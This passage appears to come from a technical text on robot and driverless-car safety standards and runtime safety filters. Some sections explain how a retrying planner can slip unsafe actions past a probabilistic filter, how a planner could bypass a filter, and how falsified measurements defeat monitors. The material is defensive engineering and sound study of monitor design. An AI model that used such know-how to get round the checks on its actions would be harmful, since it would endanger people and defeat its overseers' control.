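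ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the third quartile of volunteers' pain-onset thresholds, the level at which three-quarters of them had already reported slight pain. The limits therefore leave a margin before injury, but contact at the limit can still be slightly painful for most people. Engineers often describe the limits, inaccurately, as a ban on contact beyond the onset of pain.

### Objections to the data

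Behrens and Pliske of Fraunhofer tested ten people with the same kind of probe as the Mainz team. Pain occurred at similar forces in both studies, but at far lower pressures in the Fraunhofer tests, especially where soft tissue covers bone. The table compares the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, which come from the Mainz study, with those from the Fraunhofer tests.

| Body location | Clamping pressure, ISO/TS 15066 (N/cm²) | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer (N/cm²) | Clamping force, Fraunhofer (N) | Impact force, Fraunhofer (N) |
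|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Palm, dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 190 | 480 |
| Middle of shin | 220 | 210 | 150 | 270 |

Ten people is a small group, but a South Korean team that tested 90 men at 15 body locations found pressures much closer to Fraunhofer's. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later article from the Fraunhofer group, reports that the pressure film did not cover the whole face of the probe. Both German teams therefore estimated the missing values, and the Fraunhofer group could not confirm that such estimates are correct. The evidence suggests that several of ISO's pressure limits are too high, but it does not show by exactly how much.

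ISO/TS 15066 also sets its impact limits at twice its clamping limits. The Fraunhofer results support a factor of about 2.6 for force on the forefinger pads, but only 1.3 for the abdomen and the shoulder muscle. For impact pressure on the breastbone, they give a limit of 90 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 240 from doubling ISO's clamping value. In the cardboard-corner example, the lower limit would cut the arm's permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.20 metres a second.

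Assessors can disagree even about the type of contact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found conflicting definitions of contact in *ISO/TS 15066* and demonstrated the consequences with four commercial robots. If one assessor calls a collision clamping and another calls it an impact, the second may allow twice the force.

*Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported the objection that limits based on the onset of pain restrict robots too much. Pain is also an indirect measure of injury, because it depends on mood and attention. But the Fraunhofer group knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury with several volunteers, and researchers cannot ethically injure enough people to build a full table of injury thresholds.

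Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition despite these objections. The limits are in an annex provided only for information, whereas the separation formula is in a binding one. Designers who set their own limits from the Fraunhofer data would have stronger evidence for them, but their robots would be slower.

Accident records cannot yet show whether a limit meant to prevent bruises is right. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the people struck were near the robot for maintenance, which confirms the pattern of the early factory accidents. But the count covers only deaths, so it is of little use for judging such a limit, and it ends before many robots worked without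 fences.

### How robots stop, and how reliably

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, and brakes bring the robot to rest.
- Category 1 uses the motors to stop the robot under control, then cuts their power.
- Category 2 stops the robot under control and leaves the power on, so the motors hold it in place.

If the warehouse robot is moving at full speed with a box held high, a category 0 stop might tip it over, so category 1 is a better choice for most emergencies. Category 2 suits a brief pause while someone crosses the aisle. It needs an additional safety function, monitored standstill, which checks that the robot stays still while its motors have power.

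A robot's stopping distance grows with its speed and load. Hartmann and colleagues explain that manufacturers must measure stopping at 33%, 66% and 100% of a robot's maximum speed, load and reach. The 2025 edition exempts robots with a function that limits their stopping time or distance. This function does the same job as the switching logic in a Simplex system.

The standard also sets how reliable each function has to be. The 2011 edition required performance level d, less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, for nearly every function. According to IBF Solutions, the defaults in Part 2 of the 2025 edition still require level d for a protective stop, which a scanner or similar device triggers, and for the function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second in reduced-speed mode. They require only level c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button.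 Designers can depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

Part 1 relaxes the requirement for very weak robots because they can do little harm. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. Its safety functions need only level b, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as level d.

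A default level does not depend on how often a particular planner steers toward people. Level d would let the warehouse robot's scanner fail almost nine times as often as the robot's collision target allows. The more thorough assessment is safer for an agent with an unpredictable planner, even when the default would satisfy the standard.

### Validating the whole installation

An integrator who buys a certified arm still has most of the validation to do. For the warehouse robot, the work would include these steps:

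1. Check every safety setting against the design. The 2025 edition provides for checksums, short codes calculated from the settings that reveal whether anyone has altered them.
2. Trigger each safety function, and confirm that the robot stops correctly when someone disconnects a sensor.
3. Stage approaches from different directions and measure the gap that remains.
4. Measure the force and pressure wherever the arm, gripper or box could foreseeably touch someone, using the heaviest load and the sharpest edges.

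The tool and the load need as much attention as the arm because they are usually what touches the person. A padded arm holding a sheet of metal can cut someone at a speed that would be harmless if it were holding a box of tissues. When a warehouse starts stocking a new product, the old contact measurements may no longer apply.

This procedure works best when the robot repeats a fixed program, because the integrator can then list the likely points of contact. The integrator cannot complete this list if a planner chooses a new path for every order. The integrator can instead set limits that are safe for the worst contact the robot could make, but the robot must then move every box as slowly as the most dangerous one. Moving safer loads faster would require the protective function to identify what the gripper is holding without relying on the planner. Force limits also do not cover loads that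 are dangerous for other reasons, such as an open bottle of acid. This problem becomes more common when language models plan a robot's tasks.

### Mobile robots and care robots

When a warehouse robot has an arm mounted on a mobile platform, ISO 10218 covers the arm but excludes hazards from the platform's movement.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, specifies test pieces for checking that trucks detect people. One is a cylinder 200 millimetres across and 600 millimetres long that lies on the floor across the truck's path. Testing only with upright dummies would not show whether a truck can detect a person lying down.

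In the United States, the R15.08 series of standards covers industrial mobile robots, including those with arms. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it has three parts. Part 1 (2020, reaffirmed without technical changes in 2026) is for manufacturers, and Part 2 (2023) is for integrators and covers whole fleets. Part 3, new in 2026, sets out the responsibilities of users, such as warehouse operators. Users need their own part because they control much of the risk, including where people walk, whether the floor is dry and who receives training. Part 1 mostly assumes that people near the robots have had such training, but a visiting delivery driver may not have.

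ISO's international equivalent, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, is still a working draft. It does not cover driverless trucks, which fall under ISO 3691-4, or robots that must actively balance, which fall under a separate draft.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including robots that carry people or help them move. Some of these robots must touch their users to work, so a separation distance cannot protect those users. The users may be children or people who are frail or ill, whereas ISO 10218 was written for robots used around working adults. DGUV warns that the Mainz pain thresholds do not readily apply to sick people, so designers of care robots cannot simply reuse the industrial limits.

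### The EU Machinery Regulation

In Europe, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of the 2025 edition gained harmonised status under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027 and adds rules for machine learning.

The strictest rule applies to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers cannot certify these themselves, even if they follow a harmonised standard, and must have them assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in. If the warehouse robot used a learning camera system to recognise people and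 cut the drive, that system would need an outside assessment. Under this rule, the robot's task planner would need one only if it also performed a safety function.

Other rules also apply to the planner. A control system that evolves and operates with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data on its software's safety decisions and keep them for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

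The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but manufacturers could argue that a camera model no longer evolves if they train it before sale and never change it. The risk of missed hazards is much the same, since either kind of system can fail to recognise a kneeling worker.

An outside assessor also faces the old problem of showing that failures are rare. Demonstrating level d by testing would require a hundred robots to run day and night for almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure, and the test would have to start again if the model were retrained.

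## 2014 to 2026: checking every action of a learned controller

An engineer can read the rules of a hand-written controller and, if the program is small, prove that no input leads to a forbidden command. A controller trained from data has no such rules, because training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and no single number represents a rule such as "brake for people".

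Tools exist for proving properties of neural networks, but they struggle with large networks. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a proof may have to cover every combination. With 300 units there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers also struggle to say what they want to prove, because nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems and recommends concentrating proofs on simpler components around the learned model.

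One such component is a safety filter, which checks each action the planner proposes and passes, alters or blocks it. Engineers therefore need to verify the filter, not the planner. Four kinds have been especially influential, and they differ in how they determine which actions are safe.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system either leaves the planner in control or replaces it. Starting in 2014, Aaron Ames and colleagues developed a filter that changes a command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

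The designers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If it starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. If the machine always has some command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

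Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to the planner's. It solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise (u − u_planner)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

where u is the command that reaches the motors. If the planner's command already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. For many machines the condition is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly.

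Suppose the faster version of the warehouse robot, which can brake at 2 metres per second squared, is travelling at 2 metres per second when its scanner detects a pallet 1.15 metres ahead. The planner commands it to hold its speed. The robot would travel 0.2 metres before the next check and then need v²/4 = 1 metre to stop. The total of 1.2 metres is more than the distance to the pallet, so a Simplex system would switch to the fallback now and brake fully.

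For a barrier function, the designers can use the distance left over after braking, h = d − v²/4, which is 0.15 metres here. If the robot accelerates at u, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/2), and the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 5 per second, the limit is −1.25 m/s², so the filter replaces the command to hold speed with one to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is gentler on a heavy load than full braking. If the planner still commands a constant speed a tenth of a second later, the filter requires braking at about 1.6 m/s². If the planner turns into a clear aisle instead, the margin grows and the filter stops interfering.

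Choosing γ is another compromise between intervening early and intervening late. A robot approaching the pallet at 2 metres a second would start to slow 1.4 metres away with γ = 5, but 3 metres away with γ = 1.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) tested the method on a simulated cruise control. The car was to drive at 22 metres a second while staying at least 1.8 seconds behind a slower car. The gap was a hard limit, and the optimisation could sacrifice speed to keep it. The first version kept the gap but exceeded comfortable limits on acceleration and braking. The researchers then built a limit of a quarter of the force of gravity into h, and the car began braking earlier and met every limit. A similar filter kept a simulated car within 0.9 metres of the centre of a curving lane.

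The first version shows how easily designers can choose a bad h. If h does not account for the limits of the brakes, it may require a command that the machine cannot carry out. Ames and colleagues worked out suitable functions by hand for these two problems and left open how to find them for machines in general.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but stuck, a problem described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). Suppose a pillar stands exactly between the warehouse robot and its shelf. The planner tells the robot to go forward, the filter removes the forward motion, and neither steers it sideways. The robot stays there until something else changes its route.

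### Reachability analysis

Designers who can't guess a good h can compute the dangerous states instead. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, define a reachable set as the states from which some control can drive a system into a target despite the worst disturbance. For collision avoidance, the target is a collision, and engineers look for the states from which no control can keep the system out of it.

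A toy version of the warehouse robot shows how the computation works. The robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step, and then it moves the number of cells equal to its new speed.

1. Mark the states in which every command causes a crash at once. At speed 3 the robot must move at least two cells, so having fewer than two free cells ahead is fatal. At speed 2, it is fatal to have none.
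2. Mark the states from which every command leads to a marked state. At speed 3 with two free cells, even braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with no free cells, so this state is lost too.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Here no further states are lost, so at speed 3 the robot needs at least three free cells.

In a real system the states are continuous. Engineers define a function l(x) that is zero or negative in a collision, such as the gap between the robot and a person. They compute a value V(x), the smallest gap that would occur if the robot responded as well as it could. If V(x) is positive, a collision is avoidable. The filter can pass the planner's commands through unchanged until V(x) is close to zero, and then apply the command that best avoids a collision.

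This gives the largest possible safe set, so the filter intervenes no earlier than it must. But engineers usually compute V on a grid, and, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 values. A robot and a walking person need at least six dimensions (two for their relative position, and a speed and a heading for each), or a trillion values, which take up about 8 terabytes of memory. Chen and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five dimensions.

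Researchers found an exact shortcut for systems that split into independent parts. If four dimensions separate into two pairs, engineers can solve two problems of 10,000 values each instead of one of 100 million. Most machines do not separate so neatly, so researchers have turned to approximations.

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) replaces the large table with a few classifiers. For many machines, the best command for avoiding danger is always an extreme one, such as full left or full right, so the classifiers only have to choose between extremes. The number of classifiers at each time step does not depend on the number of state dimensions. The researchers compared the method with grid calculations in two simulated scenarios and then tested it on a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone, in a room with motion-tracking cameras.

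A later method, DeepReach, trains a neural network to approximate V. This makes larger problems practical, but the filter then depends on a learned component that may be wrong. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes an attempt to recover formal guarantees for safe sets computed this way.

### Shielding

Some safety rules are about the order of events more than distances and speeds. For example, a warehouse robot must not drive off until its arm is down. Shielding turns rules like this into a list of permitted actions.

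Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain it with a controller that learns to fill a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They write the rules in temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step", here a second later. The rule for closing the valve is

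G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The designers also supply a rough model of the tank, in which up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. A program combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst flows the model allows. The program then works backwards from the losing states, as in the toy example above, and forbids every action that could let the opponent win.

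The resulting shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. None of the rules includes this limit, but it follows from them because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed and the network learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, a shield enforced two rules without changing the learner's performance.

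A shield can correct unsafe actions after the learner chooses them. If the learner then receives the reward for the corrected action, it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one. Even if the designers penalise unsafe choices, nothing guarantees that the learner will stop making them, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training.

The main drawback is that a shield needs a model of everything the environment might do. If the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres a second but the model assumes a lower limit, the shield may let the tank overflow. Later researchers have developed shields that use probabilities, shields for several agents at once, and shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that analyses the states the agent could soon reach as the agent runs, instead of analysing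 every state in advance.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A shield has to keep the system safe against anything its model allows an imaginary opponent to do. This would be too strict on a road, because a car surrounded by others can't prevent them all from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set the more modest goal that a car should never cause an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty of care as formulas.

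The best-known formula gives the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula covers a bad but plausible case in which the car in front, travelling at speed w, brakes as hard as it reasonably can, at a rate B. The following car, travelling at speed v, takes ρ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b or harder.

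Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the formula | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Following car travels during the response time | 10.25 |
| Following car brakes from 21 metres a second | 55.1 |
| Front car brakes (subtracted) | −25 |
| Minimum distance | 40.4 |

If the response takes one second, the minimum distance rises to 56.5 metres. When a car gets closer than the minimum, it must brake, even if its planner selects a different action.

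The result depends heavily on the chosen values, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say companies and regulators need to agree on them. If B is large, cars leave gaps that other drivers will fill, and if it is small, they leave too little room when the car in front brakes unusually hard. No ordinary value of B covers a front car that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. The follower might then crash despite obeying the rule, and it would not be at fault under the model.

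*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proves the model safe and optimal for cars following one another along a road. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The researchers then translated the model into Python by steps that preserve the proof, and ran it in simulation with monitors that detect when the simulated cars depart from the model.

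*Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to automatic braking in cars that people drive. The guarantee of no accidents holds only if everyone on the road follows the rules, which human drivers will not always do.

### When the planner can try again

All four designs are meant to make safety depend only on the filter, so that engineers can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine when this holds in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They find that with one common way of checking actions, safety also depends on the planner.

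Suppose a filter tests each proposed action and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. The planner proposes an action, and if the filter rejects it, the planner proposes another. Many modern planners work like this, including language models. If every proposal is unsafe and the test errors are independent, the chance that the filter admits at least one of k proposals is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious. It only has to keep trying different actions.

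Independence between tests raises the risk here, unlike with backups, where it improves reliability, because each test gives an unsafe action another chance to get through. If the filter made the same error on every proposal, the risk would stay at 5%. The risk would be highest if the errors never overlapped, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

The fix is to certify the whole set of permitted actions at once. Before the warehouse robot's planner proposes anything, the filter might calculate that any speed up to 1.2 metres a second is safe, except in the left-hand aisle. The planner can then make any number of proposals, but the robot carries out only those in the set. The relevant risk is the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this equals the probability of an unsafe proposal getting through with the worst possible planner, even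 one with access to the true state of the world and to exactly where the filter is wrong.

The guarantee also requires that the planner cannot bypass the filter. The filter must replace any action outside the certified set with the fallback, and the planner must have no other route to the motors, such as a maintenance port. The planner can safely shrink the certified set but must not be able to enlarge it. A filter that skips its check when the planner reports high confidence can be bypassed, because a bad planner can always report high confidence.

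Under these conditions, and whatever planner is in use, the probability of a safety violation over a whole period of operation is at most

Γ + Σε + η

- Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the filter considers possible.
- Σε is the chance of an error in working out the permitted set, added up over every check.
- η is the risk left over from the design, for example because the brakes may fail.

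The middle term can grow quickly. A filter that runs ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of error, those chances add up to 0.29. Wan and colleagues therefore advise designers to compute the set by a fixed procedure, such as geometry, that adds no random error of its own, so that the middle term is zero.

Simplex systems, barrier functions and shields already fit this pattern if they receive the true state and use correct models. The retry problem mainly affects filters that check proposals one at a time with a learned score or a statistical test.

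The theorem's bound does not depend on the planner, but the value of η must hold for every planner, including one that triggers the emergency brakes every few seconds and wears them out. Designers therefore still need to count how often a new planner triggers the fallback. Wan and colleagues also assume that the safe actions for each state are known. Finding them is the hard problem that barrier functions and reachability analysis address.

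### When two situations look alike

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every filter, however clever. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the filter must tell them apart from its sensor data. Then

missed hazards + false alarms + δ ≥ 1

The first term is the chance of permitting the action when it is unsafe, and the second is the chance of refusing it when it is safe. The third, δ, measures how different the data look in the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable).

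A warehouse robot's laser scanner cannot distinguish a dry floor from an oily one, so δ is 0. If the filter permits full speed on 99% of dry floors, it must also permit it on at least 99% of oily ones. Taking more measurements with the same scanner doesn't help. If the designers add a floor camera that raises δ to 0.9, a filter that still blocks full speed on only 1% of dry floors would permit it on at least 9% of oily ones. To reduce that 9% to 0.1%, the filter would have to block full speed on at least 9.9% of dry floors.

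Designers can avoid the bound by removing the need for the filter to tell the situations apart. They can keep oil out of the building, or have the robot drive everywhere at a speed that is safe on oil. If no useful action is safe in both situations, the robot has to use its fallback.

### False measurements

An attacker can deliberately make two situations look alike. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies mobile phone networks where a monitor checks a learned controller but gets many of its measurements from customers' phones. Checking that a message comes from a genuine phone isn't enough, because an attacker can create bad reception, which the phone will then report accurately.

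Engineers can measure the rate of random errors and allow for it, but an attacker can choose the most harmful error and when it occurs. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, the monitor can keep its guarantee against an attacker who controls q measurement channels only if it could still determine whether the system is safe after losing any 2q channels. Suppose two scanners on the warehouse robot report an obstacle at 1 metre and at 3 metres. If an attacker could control either scanner, the monitor cannot tell which distance is correct. With three scanners, of which the attacker controls at most one, at least two will agree on the true distance.

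The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not its full state, which can make the task easier. In his example network, a monitor that had to reconstruct the full state could tolerate one corrupted channel, one that only had to detect outages in individual cells could tolerate two, and one that watched the total load could tolerate three. Protected sensors helped even more: adding enough measurements that no phone could influence raised the number from two to six.

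Even with too few good channels, the monitor can act on the worst state consistent with its data. The robot with two disagreeing scanners would brake for the obstacle at 1 metre. This prevents missed hazards, but it lets an attacker stop the robot at any time.

### Monitors that use learned components

Cautious monitors cause many false alarms, and a learned model could often help them avoid these. Safety standards for cars and aircraft normally forbid monitors from relying on such a model, because an error in it could disable the monitor. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues including Lui Sha (2026) derive conditions under which they think designers may relax this rule.

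The first example is a car whose learned system detects obstacles and plans the route. A separate monitor applies a simple geometric method to laser measurements. Engineers can prove that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor. The guaranteed detection distance is therefore longer for taller obstacles, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within it. The monitor brakes when the learned system misses an obstacle, but it has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for objects beside the road.

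Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned system's lane markings. They classify learned functions by how they connect to the obstacle detector:

| Learned function | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, such as lane detection | Yes | An error in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor through it |
| Feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preparation | No | One error could blind both the detector and the monitor |
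| Depends on the obstacle detector, such as route planning | Not covered | It would create a loop, which the analysis leaves out |

Each of three versions of a simulated car drove ten times toward a parked obstacle that the learned system failed to detect. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, and both monitored versions always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, the original monitor let the car finish its route only once. The monitor with lane information let it finish seven times, without a collision.

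When the monitor rejects a plan, it can also send the planner the reason and allow another attempt. In a separate simulation, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Retrying is safe as long as the check is a sound proof rather than a test that misses 5% of unsafe plans.

Bansal and colleagues call lane and obstacle detection independent because neither feeds the other, but the two can still fail together. In their experiment, both came from one end-to-end driving model that used the same sensor data. Glare or a flaw in the shared part of the model could make it miss a car and misplace the lane at the same moment, a common-cause failure. The monitor might then treat a car straight ahead as if it were in the next lane.

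Their guarantee excludes this case, as did the original one, but the case is more dangerous under the new design. Suppose both functions fail and each error has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection. By their formulas, the chance of an unsafe action is 75% without a monitor, 50% with the original monitor and 62.5% with the one that uses lane data. They argue correctly that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, but a monitor should not add a second way for that fault to kill someone. The proof also assumes static obstacles and working sensors, so it does not yet justify using the design on a street with pedestrians.

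### Safe at every step, but failing the task

A filter can approve every movement of a robot that is doing the wrong thing. If the warehouse robot's planner sends it into an aisle closed for repairs, a filter that checks only distances and speeds will steer it around the warning cones and into the aisle.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured this gap in a driving simulator. Each car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel ran out. The researchers inserted faults, such as a skipped checkpoint, into the high-level commands and ran each design 108 times.

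| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Rate of restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Monitor for the current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Monitor that predicts driving and mission | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

The Simplex monitor worked as intended, but it did not cover checkpoints or zones. The monitor of the current mission state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. Prediction helped, as reachability analysis does, because a car may pass the last point at which it could obey a rule long before it breaks that rule.

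Even the best design failed in about a quarter of runs, although the researchers had given it the mission's rules in a form it could check. For a warehouse robot, someone would have to list which aisles are closed, when they reopen and which deliveries cannot wait, and keep that list up to date.

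## 2016 to 2026: showing that a driverless car is safe before release

A driverless car has to follow many more rules than a warehouse robot, on streets its designers do not control. Checking each of its commands does not show that the whole car is safe enough to release. The most obvious way to test the whole car is to drive it and count the crashes.

### Driving the miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

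The table gives the distances for three outcomes and how long 100 cars would take to drive them day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
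| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The distances in the last row come from

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are very hard to prove. A car that is 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

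As with any zero-failure test, the count holds only while the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini repeats in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Driverless cars rarely meet this condition. The robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a filing by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At that pace, Waymo would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. It began replacing the software release it was using at the time after about seven weeks, or 14 million miles.

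Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that a driverless car is safe through test driving alone. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot programmes, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### Scenario catalogues

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by going straight to the difficult situations. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard, describes how to build a catalogue of these situations. It sorts the sources of difficulty into three groups: what the car perceives, what other traffic does, and how the car responds to its own controls.

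The catalogue for motorway traffic combines three kinds of road (main carriageway, merge and exit), two actions by the automated car (keeping its lane and changing lane) and four by a neighbouring car (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up and slowing down). This gives 24 basic scenarios. Each is a template with numbers to fill in, such as the gap a car leaves when it cuts in. Testers expect the automated car to avoid only those crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent.

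*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, the EU's approval law for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to cover ordinary traffic, critical situations such as heavy rain or glare, and failures of the car's parts.

A car that passes every scenario in a catalogue may still crash in one that nobody included. The results also give no crash rate, because a catalogue does not show how often each scenario occurs on the road.

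### Simulating rare crashes

Testers can estimate a crash rate by simulating traffic, but if crashes are rare, most of the simulated driving is as uneventful as the real kind. Importance sampling avoids this. Testers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, then correct for having done so:

crash rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ c(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here N is the number of simulated runs, and the sum covers all of them. For a run in situation x, c(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The situation occurs with frequency p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation.

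Suppose that 1 in 100,000 cars that cut in leaves a gap of less than five metres. The automated car crashes in 1 in 100 of these close cases and never in the others, so its true rate is one crash per 10 million cut-ins. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. If testers instead make half of the simulated cut-ins close ones, they need only 20,000 runs, a fifty-thousandth as many, to produce about 100 crashes. They then weight each crash by the real share of close cut-ins divided by the simulated share, 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 20,000, or one in 10 million.

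Testers usually don't know beforehand which situations are dangerous. Search programs can find them by changing the gap, speed or timing a little at a time and keeping the changes that bring the cars closer together. Finding many crashes this way does not show that the car is unsafe until someone has worked out how often those situations occur in real driving.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the traffic data. If close cut-ins happen ten times as often as they do in the data, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. If the simulated brakes work better than real ones on a wet road, the estimate will be too low, and more runs won't show by how much. A situation that the simulator cannot produce, such as a person walking a bicycle across a dark road, adds nothing to the estimate, no matter how many deaths it causes on real roads. Testers can check a simulator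 by repeating some scenarios on a track, but they have the least real data about the rare crashes that matter most.

### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of the IEC 61508 standard, deals with parts and software that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers cars that work as designed but still cause harm, because their sensors or software are not good enough for the situation or because someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. EU law has a similar category for hazards "without system faults", such as a missed detection in fog.

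ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the car or narrowing its operating domain, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. For the warehouse robot, low sun that blinds a camera is a known hazard once someone has noticed it. A new shrink-wrap that reflects the scanner's laser away might be an unknown one.

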